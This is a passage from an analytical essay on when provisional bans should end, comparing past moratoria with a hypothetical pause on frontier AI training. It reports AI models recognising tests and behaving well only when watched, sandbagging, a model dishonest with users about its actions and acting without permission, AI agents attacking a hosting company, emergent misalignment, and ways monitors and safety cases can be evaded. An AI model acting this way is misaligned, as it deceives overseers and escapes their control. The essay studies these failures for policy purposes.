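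Ministers promised to keep the moratorium until there was compelling new evidence that operators could predict and manage earthquakes, but they did not say how accurate the predictions had to be. In April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices, they asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had advanced. The Survey found that the risk needed more study, but Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium that September anyway.

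Truss resigned within a month. On 27 October her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium, citing the 2019 manifesto. During the five weeks it was lifted, no company fracked a well and the evidence on earthquakes did not change. Because the moratorium was a policy of refusing consent, each government could change it with a statement to Parliament. Labour, which won the 2024 election, promised in its manifesto to ban fracking permanently.

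### Conditions that outsiders could check

The table separates the two gain-of-function restrictions because they had different exit conditions.

| Restriction | Stated exit condition | Could outsiders check it? | Did research change the decision? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards better evaluated, or spread prevented | Only roughly | Partly; work on weaker bacteria helped | Mostly ended after seven months |
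| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Government adopts a new policy | Yes | Yes; it shaped the new rules | Ended more than two years late |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | New policy; later also guidance and a review body | Yes, but officials added to it | The order commissioned none | Permanent funding ban for some work |
| Whaling, 1982 | Assessment by 1990, then reconsideration | The deadline only | No | Still in force |
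| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | Expiry after five years | Yes | No | Extended five times, to 2030 |
| Five hormones, 2003 | None beyond regular review | No | No | Still provisional |
| Fracking, 2019 | Compelling new evidence | No | No | Lifted for five weeks, then restored |

Outsiders could check only the conditions that depended on a date or an official document, such as whether five years had passed in Switzerland or whether the US government had adopted a policy. But neither event showed whether the activity was safe. In 2014 the US government could have met its condition by adopting a bad policy, and in 2026 it added new conditions after meeting the original one.

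The conditions that concerned the danger were too vague to check. Two honest geologists could read the same review and disagree about whether the evidence was compelling. The whaling rule is the exception, because it uses a fixed calculation to set a catch limit from whale counts. Scientists needed about a decade to develop it, and it came too late to be part of the agreement governments made in 1982. Governments that opposed whaling had never agreed that it could resume if the whales recovered.

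### When research changed the outcome

Research made the clearest difference to the 2014 funding pause. The advisory board had a commissioned study, and the government was waiting for the board's advice before writing a policy. The officials who paused the funding also wanted to resume at least some of it. At Asilomar, too, most of the people deciding when to resume were scientists who wanted to do the experiments. That gave them a strong motive to look for safeguards, but may also have made them too ready to count on bacteria that nobody had yet built.

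Few people with influence in Switzerland were eager for the moratorium to end. The main farmers' union supported it, shoppers distrusted GM food, and the research had found that the crops offered little economic benefit. A favourable safety assessment removed only one reason for the moratorium. Parliament was entitled to keep it for the others, but could no longer claim to be waiting for the results of NRP 59.

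Whaling is similar, except that the disagreement is partly about whether people should kill whales at all. In 2018 a majority of the Commission's voting members backed a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. A government that holds this view has no reason to change its vote when a stock recovers. Ending the ban requires a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place, whatever the Scientific Committee reports.

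The length of a ban is poor evidence of whether it was justified. The whaling ban probably helped some species to recover, and several stocks remain depleted. The hormone ban is harder to defend as a provisional measure, because its official justification is still that information is missing, and the 2007 review did not supply that information.

It is also hard to say which restrictions ended too soon. By the stricter reading of the 1974 letter, the scientists at Asilomar resumed before they had evaluated the hazards, though later research mostly suggests that they had overestimated those hazards. They could not have known this in 1975, so their decision seems better justified by their keeping the most dangerous experiments on hold than by how it turned out. The fracking moratorium ended too soon by the government's own test, but no wells were fracked in the five weeks it was lifted, so lifting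 it caused no earthquakes and gave ministers none of the data they had wanted from drilling.

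## The duty to do research while the restriction lasts

The 2014 American pause on virus research and the Swiss moratorium on GM crops both led to careful studies, but only the American findings changed the decision. A duty to seek the evidence whose absence justified the restriction can therefore fail even if the scientists do good work. The duty must specify questions whose answers could change the decision, who will answer them, who pays, which AI models the researchers may examine, and what they must publish and by when.

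### Choosing the questions

One way to choose research questions is to list every result a study might produce and what the authority would do in each case. If the authority would keep the restriction whatever the result, the study may still be worth doing, but it does not fulfil the duty.

The earlier formula makes this more exact. Suppose the restriction should stay until the probability of danger, now 10%, falls below 1%. Researchers propose a test that safe models always pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass brings the probability below 1% only if fewer than one in eleven dangerous models would also pass. If half of them would, a pass lowers the probability only to about 5%, and the restriction stays. A legislature can therefore ask for a test with a stated error rate, which is much easier to check than a request for more safety research. However, measuring the error rate requires some dangerous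 models to test.

### When a pause stops its own evidence

Banning an import does not usually stop anyone from studying it. While Japan banned American cherries, American scientists could still fumigate the fruit and count the surviving moths. But an AI model does not exist until it is trained, so a ban on frontier training may leave researchers without the systems they need to study.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would harm research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers make progress by seeing how a model misbehaves, trying a fix and checking the result. A pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, the strongest at the time, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She compares this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers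 had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on and, in her view, their theoretical work achieved very little.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pause today would leave researchers with many capable models that have serious failures to study. IFP, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that recent security incidents showed that AI companies were already struggling to monitor and control their new models. But Belrose's more general point still holds, because testing a correction on a weak model can't confirm that it will work on a stronger one.

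Another essay from 2023, *We're not ready*, replies that researchers can learn a huge amount from the best existing models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, likewise says that there are far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. This backlog would keep researchers busy through a short pause, but their work might not answer the question that led the legislature to impose it.

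If stronger models make for better research, that is a reason to pause later. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) calls this a "surgical pause". It would begin just before developers build a dangerous system, so that researchers have the most advanced models that are still safe to study. But perhaps nobody will recognise that moment until it has passed.

### Do findings carry over to larger models?

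Some failures may hardly appear in small models. One is emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect in both of two attempts. Three others showed it once. A laboratory with only small models could easily have dismissed the effect as noise.

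The model size at which the effect appears may depend on the training data, since Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which training on medical data produced it in a model with 32 billion parameters. They also found that stopping training early avoided the effect in five of the seven runs that had produced it, while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was learning.

A remedy that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Wen and his colleagues built research agents from copies of the company's Claude model to look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. People may one day face a similar problem when they have to train systems more capable than themselves. On a strong model with 4 billion parameters, human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance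 and the best the strong model could achieve, while the agents closed 97%. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this result is far from conclusive.

A later project had more success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed remedies for ten failures, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. If developers increase training data in step with model size, a model with 4.7 times the parameters takes about 22 times the training compute. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures,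 and the larger models were still well short of the frontier.

There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with trends from small models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, treats the effort needed to make a model meet a fixed safety target as a power of the model's size. When several kinds of failure add to that effort, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, even if it is barely visible at first. For example, suppose the total effort at size N is

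N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5.

The second term is about 1% of the total at N = 1, half at N = 100, and 99% at N = 10,000. Anyone who fitted a curve to the smallest models would badly underestimate the work needed for the largest.

Canale also measured this effort on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size. Correcting risky attitudes that models expressed in their answers took effort that grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters, so a model 144 times as large needed about 11 times the effort. The growth was steeper among the larger models, as the argument predicts. This is a pilot study by a single author, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

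To study dangerous behaviour without a dangerous model, researchers often deliberately train a small model, called a model organism, to misbehave. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that findings about the inner workings of such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. A test might therefore detect ten out of eleven model organisms and still miss most models that became dangerous without anyone intending it.

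During a pause, researchers could probably do useful work on failures they already know how to measure. They would find it much harder to rule out new failures that appear only in models above the training limit, and the legislature may mainly want to know whether such failures would occur.

### Ways of exempting research

The simplest exemption is for small training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would leave training runs below 10^22 operations unrestricted, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban anything larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about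 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the treaty, researchers could continue to study R1 but could not train another model on that scale.

The draft restricts some small-scale research too, because better algorithms make any compute limit looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 27 × 10^24. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, for instance from a published list. This would make the limit harder to evade, but a researcher with a safer way of training models would presumably have to get it approved before trying it at that scale.

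A regulator could also license particular experiments above the limit, much as EU law allows some unapproved substances to be used for tests. The licence could specify the research question, cap the compute, and require the team to stop and test the model at set points. Inspectors could check much of this from company records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to give American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to work logs, code and data on how companies use their chips.

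The objection to licensed experiments is that they create the models the legislature is worried about. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well. An inspector can confirm that a team followed its licence, but that will not help much if the model is more capable than expected or somebody steals a copy.

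Such experiments might be easier to contain and to trust at shared sites. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint in 2026, proposed "internationally governed scientific preserves" as part of a plan to stop producing chips that can train frontier models. Researchers there could still use such chips for declared, transparent work. Governments would not have to rely on one another's private laboratories, but they would have to agree on who chooses the experiments and who keeps the resulting models.

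### Safety research that improves capabilities

If safety research were entirely exempt from the restriction, an official would often be unable to tell which projects qualified. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the best-known alignment methods. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Belrose credits the method with turning unruly language models into helpful and harmless assistants, but it can also improve general performance. Canale cites earlier work in which the method raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on general tests, although it lowered those of smaller models.

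Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment also overlaps with capabilities research. Its purpose was to learn how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, but the agents succeeded by making a model better at chat, mathematics and coding. A company that only wanted a better coding model might run much the same experiment.

If companies could decide what counts as safety research, they would have a reason to apply the label too broadly. But requiring officials to approve each project would slow safety research down, as Belrose predicts. Scher, who supports a halt, acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, that inspectors would find it hard to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work.

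Even after a study is finished, officials may not know whether it has made any system safer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and may misjudge what the results imply.

### Publication instead of policing

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has suggested a way to avoid most of these judgements. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that AI companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research that they publish, or donate that compute to safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5% and rise to about 25% once the scheme was producing safety progress without advancing capabilities too much.

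Companies would have to publish the results of all work done with this share. They would also have to publish the code, with exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any advance in capabilities.

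The publication rule reduces what a company gains from cheating. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and yields a training method worth $30 million if only one company has it. If the company keeps the method secret, it makes a profit of $20 million. If it has to publish, its rivals can copy the method, and it loses most of the advantage but still bears the whole cost. It would do better to spend the compute on real safety research, or at least on something harmless, and the regulator would not have to decide which projects count as safety research.

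This incentive is imperfect, because a company with far more chips than its rivals could still profit from a method that only it can use at full scale. Publication also spreads capability advances rather than preventing them, so AI Futures wants to start at a level of compute that would be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. AI Futures assumes in its modelling that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending 5% on them directly. Its wider plan reserves another 70% for serving customers and leaves only 5% for capability research, so this leakage would double the effective total spent on capabilities.

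The rule also makes some safety research less useful. A company will be reluctant to use its best code and algorithms in experiments if competitors, including foreign ones, can read them, so its safety team may test an outdated system. If auditors let companies withhold more, the research becomes more realistic, but the rule does less to discourage companies from disguising capability work as safety research.

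AI Futures considers another version competitive with its own. Companies would keep their safety research private, while auditors checked that it was genuine and estimated how much each company could gain from any capability insights. This would protect trade secrets, but someone would again have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

Both versions set how much compute a company must use for research but let the company choose the questions. A company could meet a 25% minimum with hundreds of competent studies that have no bearing on whether to lift a restriction. The minimum can supply the resources for a research obligation, but someone must also decide which questions the research should address.

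### Who should produce the evidence

Making developers produce the evidence is attractive because they have the models, the data centres and much of the expertise, and they benefit if the restriction ends.

That benefit also creates a conflict of interest. A developer can choose favourable tests or delay publishing a bad result without falsifying anything. AI Futures expects companies to pressure outside risk assessors too, and doubts that an institution able to resist would be easy to build. Much of the evidence on whether remedies carry over to larger models comes from Anthropic or researchers working with it. Anthropic did publish the failure on Claude Sonnet 4, but a legislature should not have to rely on developers choosing to disclose such results.

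IFP similarly argues that evaluating these risks takes more than open letters and companies' private studies. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year. It also recommends that two public research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, run programmes on ways to verify how AI developers use their computing power.

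Public researchers are more independent of the companies, but they may not have enough computing power. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 advanced AI chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, buying 5,000 chips, or 5% of a 100,000-chip data centre, would cost about $156 million, nearly twice the annual budget IFP proposes. Governments that want to keep a restriction also have a conflict of interest.

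A sensible compromise is to make developers pay for the research and provide access to their models, while an independent agency chooses the questions and the researchers. Access has to include more than a chat window. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of open models at intervals during the extra training, so they could find the point at which the models turned harmful. They could not do this with OpenAI's GPT-4o because they had no access to such copies.

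### A research provision for the imaginary pause

The following provision would add a research obligation to the imaginary one-year ban on training runs above 10^27 operations.

| Matter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Questions | How often do dangerous models pass the available tests? Do harmful behaviours become more common or harder to correct as training compute grows? Can developers keep control of such models and prevent their theft? |
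| Researchers | An independent agency commissions at least two teams for each question, none employed by a developer |
| Money | Developers with data centres large enough to exceed the limit pay a levy to the agency |
| Access | Developers provide their existing models, including copies saved during training, and 5% of their compute |
| Publication | Teams publish their plans before they begin and all their results afterwards; the agency decides what is too dangerous to release |
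| Deadline | Plans within two months and a final report within nine |

The nine-month deadline leaves three months for a decision before the year ends. The agency should confirm at the start that it can finish its studies in the time available, to avoid overruns like those in New York and Switzerland.

The schedule is tight for the question about scale. A team could look for a trend by training models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, all of which the statute allows. Together, the three runs would need 1.11 × 10^26 operations, about a ninth of a single run at the limit. On 5% of one 100,000-chip data centre, at the chip speed assumed earlier, they would take about eight and a half months and leave almost no time for analysis. If three developers of that size pooled their shares, the runs would take less than three months.

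By Canale's argument, the trend might make larger models look safer than they are. If the results leave the question open, the agency could license one run slightly above the limit, at a secure site and with no commercial use of the model. It should do this only if it has first stated which result would change the decision, and if nothing seen in the smaller models suggests that the experiment would be too dangerous.

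## Criteria for lifting a restriction

Nine months into the hypothetical pause on training runs above 10^27 operations, the research agency would deliver its final report. Somebody would then have to decide whether the findings justify letting developers resume, but the statute does not yet contain a criterion for this decision. The earlier bans show how hard it is to write a criterion that concerns the danger itself and that outsiders can check.

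### Why "proven safe" cannot serve

Requiring developers to prove their models safe, the most natural criterion for lifting a restriction, would in effect turn it into a permanent ban. Researchers can only show that a model behaved well in the situations they tested, and its users will eventually put it in others. The German Constitutional Court recognised in the Kalkar case that almost nothing could be licensed if such proof were required.

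More likely, officials would accept something less than proof, and the law would not specify how much less. Companies' promises can also leave unclear how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in September 2026 that the industry should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI systems "unless and until it can be done safely". A month earlier, it had put its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs supplied "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

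*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a more practical standard, under which a system is safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk. Evidence can show whether a system meets this standard once the law specifies how much risk is acceptable, for which use of the model, and who decides.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a regulator tests a model n times and it never does anything harmful. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The regulator wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

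(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. So np is about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's failure rate is 1%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if the model fails once.

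A model that does a million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day and still stay within a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks. That may be acceptable if a failure means a rude answer. If a failure means a serious cyberattack and the public will tolerate at most one a year, the regulator would need more than a billion trials without a failure to show that the model meets that limit. Ordinary testing can therefore put useful limits on the rate of common failures, but hardly any on the rate of rare catastrophes.

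Developers can also game the test by repeating it until a model passes. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer that makes 20 attempts, changing the model trivially each time, has a 64% chance of at least one failure-free run to show the regulator. The regulator therefore has to know about every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

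### When the trials are unlike real use

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the model will do in practice. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long. If a laboratory writes 300 test scenarios and runs each one 100 times, it has 30,000 trials, but a model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so every time. In the worst case, the laboratory has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1%.

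Real use also produces situations that testers did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the tests before this internal release had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited use. Passing the original tests, however many times, could not have ruled out these failures.

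Models can also recognise that they are in a test. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But if developers train a model to stop mentioning that it is in a test, its measured rate of recognition will fall even if it recognises tests as often as before.

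Failing an alignment test is better evidence for imposing a restriction than passing one is for lifting it. A model that recognises a test has little reason to fail it on purpose, so a bad result is usually informative, but a good result may mean only that the test was easy to recognise. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was sometimes dishonest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

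### Institutions and safeguards

The easiest criterion to check is whether an institution exists. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If a pause ended when this body opened, the restricted companies would control the date and could open the body before it had competent staff. Opponents of an activity can use the same criterion to prolong a restriction by refusing to create what the law requires, much as the Swiss parliament rejected the rules farmers would have needed to grow GM crops beside ordinary ones.

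The criterion can instead specify what the institution must be able to do, but it needs careful drafting. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November OpenAI let in assessors from four organisations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that their access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would have complied with a law that merely required independent assessors inside each company. A stricter law could list the records,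 staff and models that assessors must be able to reach.

Safeguards affect the danger more directly than institutions do, and inspectors can observe many of them. For instance, they can confirm that a company has cut its training computers off from the internet, as OpenAI now does. It is harder to tell whether a safeguard works. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this attack that developers should not rely on sandboxes, the isolated environments where they run models, as their only means of containment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but an outside inspector would need a numerical threshold to check that.

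Under one of its newer rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. A regulator could test a rule like this by secretly planting violations. If monitors caught all of 300 planted violations, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss no more than 1% of such violations. This tests the safeguard itself, but only against the kinds of violation that inspectors thought to plant. Inspectors should not announce when they will plant violations, because a developer might put its best staff on duty when it expected an inspection.

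### A limit on capability

A capability limit lets developers proceed with models that are too weak to cause the harm in question. The legislature could, for example, exempt any model that scores below a set level on tests of hacking skill. AI Futures Project suggests measuring overall capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It also suggests including some private tests to make the score harder to game.

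Developers might make a model underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. AI Futures thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the skill they are testing, which should bring out any hidden abilities. Auditors could also use AI systems to search the developer's research for signs that the developer had trained the model to underperform.

Choosing the measure is difficult too. In its November 2026 proposal for industry-wide capability limits, OpenAI favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

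Regulators can measure a model's capabilities only after some training, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They therefore prefer a conservative limit on training compute, which inspectors can check in advance. A capability limit could still work if developers stopped training at intervals to test the model. But it cannot end a pause for models above the limit, which are the models the legislature in the example wants to know about.

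### Safety cases as exit tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as showing that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A safety case can combine test results with evidence about safeguards and staff, and the people who write it have to explain why this evidence supports their conclusion.

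*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes three levels of argument that an AI model is safe. An inability argument is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried, and an alignment argument is that it would not try. Inability arguments stop working as models improve. Alignment arguments depend heavily on tests that models may recognise, and one group of researchers cited in the paper makes no alignment argument, assuming for safety's sake that the model is misaligned. That leaves control arguments, which depend on safeguards keeping up with increasingly capable models.

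OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new kinds of complexity.

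The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, which could teach it to cheat elsewhere. They should have people and AI agents check the training data, and should keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that it does not learn to hide what it is thinking. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model inside the company or by the public. A safety case that followed them could therefore support permission to train a model, but would not be enough to support its release.

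IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and that each be able to veto the run. Under the proposal, managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. By November OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to public release. These are sensible rules for a company, but every reviewer works for OpenAI or sits on a committee of its foundation's board, so a statute would need an outside judge.

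An outside judge might well have rejected the safety cases that exist so far. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google's AI laboratory that its models cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while deceiving people. The reviewers found the main claim underspecified, and it was unclear which decision the safety case was meant to support. The claim was that the models lacked a dangerous internal capability, but the evidence came from watching them perform particular tasks, so good results supported the claim only weakly. The reviewers also doubted that tests of outward behaviour could by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment. They applied the standards for deploying a model, which are stricter than those for research, but a decision to lift a pause would need standards at least that strict.

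Critics disagree about how to organise a safety case. Safety engineers normally list the hazards first and then show that they have dealt with each one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes frontier AI work's departure from this practice as surprising. Mowshowitz, commenting on OpenAI's guidelines, worries about relying on lists of risks at all. He calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but does not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. For known hazards, such as theft of a model, the engineers' method seems clearly better because a reviewer can see what is missing. Mowshowitz's worry applies to hazards nobody has thought of, which are a large part of the reason for pausing runs above 10^27 operations.

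A developer can game a safety case by choosing favourable evidence and presenting it in a document too long for anyone to check. One defence is to pay a second team to write a counter-case arguing that the system is dangerous. Another is to break the safety case into claims that outsiders can investigate. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how six people from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations inside OpenAI, will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine whether training encouraged such subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If the monitors are poor, they could miss attempts in internal use, so finding none would be weak evidence that none occurred.

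Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. If lifting a pause depended on a safety case, the regulator should set these terms instead of the company.

### A ceiling on estimated risk

AI Futures proposes a more direct criterion, a ceiling on the risk itself. Its example is a rule that each company must incur less than a 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or of people permanently losing control of their future. If the risk is the same every month and the months are independent, a company exactly at the ceiling would have a

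1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

chance of causing such a catastrophe within a year. For three companies with independent risks, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. If all three depended on the same safety method, which either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, the combined figure could be as low as 11%.

AI Futures calls this threshold "enormously high". It notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit.

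The figure comes from estimating how much risk the United States could avoid on its own without losing its lead over China. The example assumes that companies going at full speed would take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. It also assumes that assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed, but at about 40% under risk limits. Dividing the 40% among three companies gives roughly 1% per company per month. AI Futures is highly uncertain about all these inputs and would tighten or relax the ceiling depending on what China did.

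The calculation holds if the dangerous period lasts about as long as it would at full speed, since three companies at the ceiling reach a total risk of 40% after 17 months. But the companies are supposed to slow down, which would lengthen that period. Over three years, the same ceiling would permit a total risk of 66%, not far below the 75% that the assessors expected without any limits. Keeping the total to 40% over three years would require a ceiling a little under 0.5% a month. A monthly ceiling should therefore come with a limit on total risk.

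The case for a risk ceiling is that it rewards companies for reducing the danger, while a limit on compute rewards them only for training less. A company could stay under the ceiling by using less efficient but safer methods, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. It could also advance faster when it had good evidence that this was safe. Risk has to be estimated in advance, because an irreversible failure leaves no chance to correct the mistake. AI Futures would have several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and would then take a weighted average of their estimates.

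Nobody can check whether these estimates are right. By the 3/n formula, it would take 300 company-months without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below 1% a month. For three companies, that is more than eight years, during which the models would change many times. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how they are combined. If two assessors say 0.1% and a third says 5%, the plain average is 1.7% and the company fails, but it would pass if the regulator used the median, 0.1%. Whoever chooses the assessors and their weights may in effect decide whether the company passes.

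AI Futures itself warns that companies would put pressure on assessors, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. It adds that assessors might miss harms that spread beyond a company, such as rivals stealing its model. The existing outside assessment that AI Futures cites, by the research group METR, does not try to quantify risk. AI Futures still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best form of regulation, but proposes starting with simpler limits on compute because they need less preparation and judgement.

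A risk ceiling fits awkwardly with a provisional measure. If assessors can defend an estimate of 1% a month, the evidence is probably no longer insufficient in the WTO's sense, and the restriction needs an ordinary justification whether the estimate is above or below the ceiling. If they cannot, the ceiling gives a false impression of precision.

### Expert agreement and public consent

The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, would keep a prohibition in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". A panel or survey can show whether experts agree, but the result depends heavily on who counts as an expert. AI researchers know the technology best, though many work for companies that want to resume training. They also disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents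 from leading AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task.

Requiring full consensus would give a small minority a veto, as the three-quarters rule does in whaling. A regulator could choose a panel before the research results arrive, have its members give their estimates anonymously, and require, say, three-quarters of them to put the danger below a stated level. This test is clearer than asking for broad agreement, but the panel's judgment would still be limited by the evidence available to it.

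Public consent can settle how much risk people accept. The European Commission's Communication calls the acceptable level of risk a political matter, and OpenAI has written that whether to proceed with self-improving AI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Voters can express such a choice in a referendum, as the Swiss did on GM crops, or through their legislature. The result is easy to observe, though the wording of the question and an expensive campaign can influence it. But a vote to resume does not make a model less likely to cause harm, so someone still has to assess how much risk there is.

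### Whether lifting should need stronger evidence

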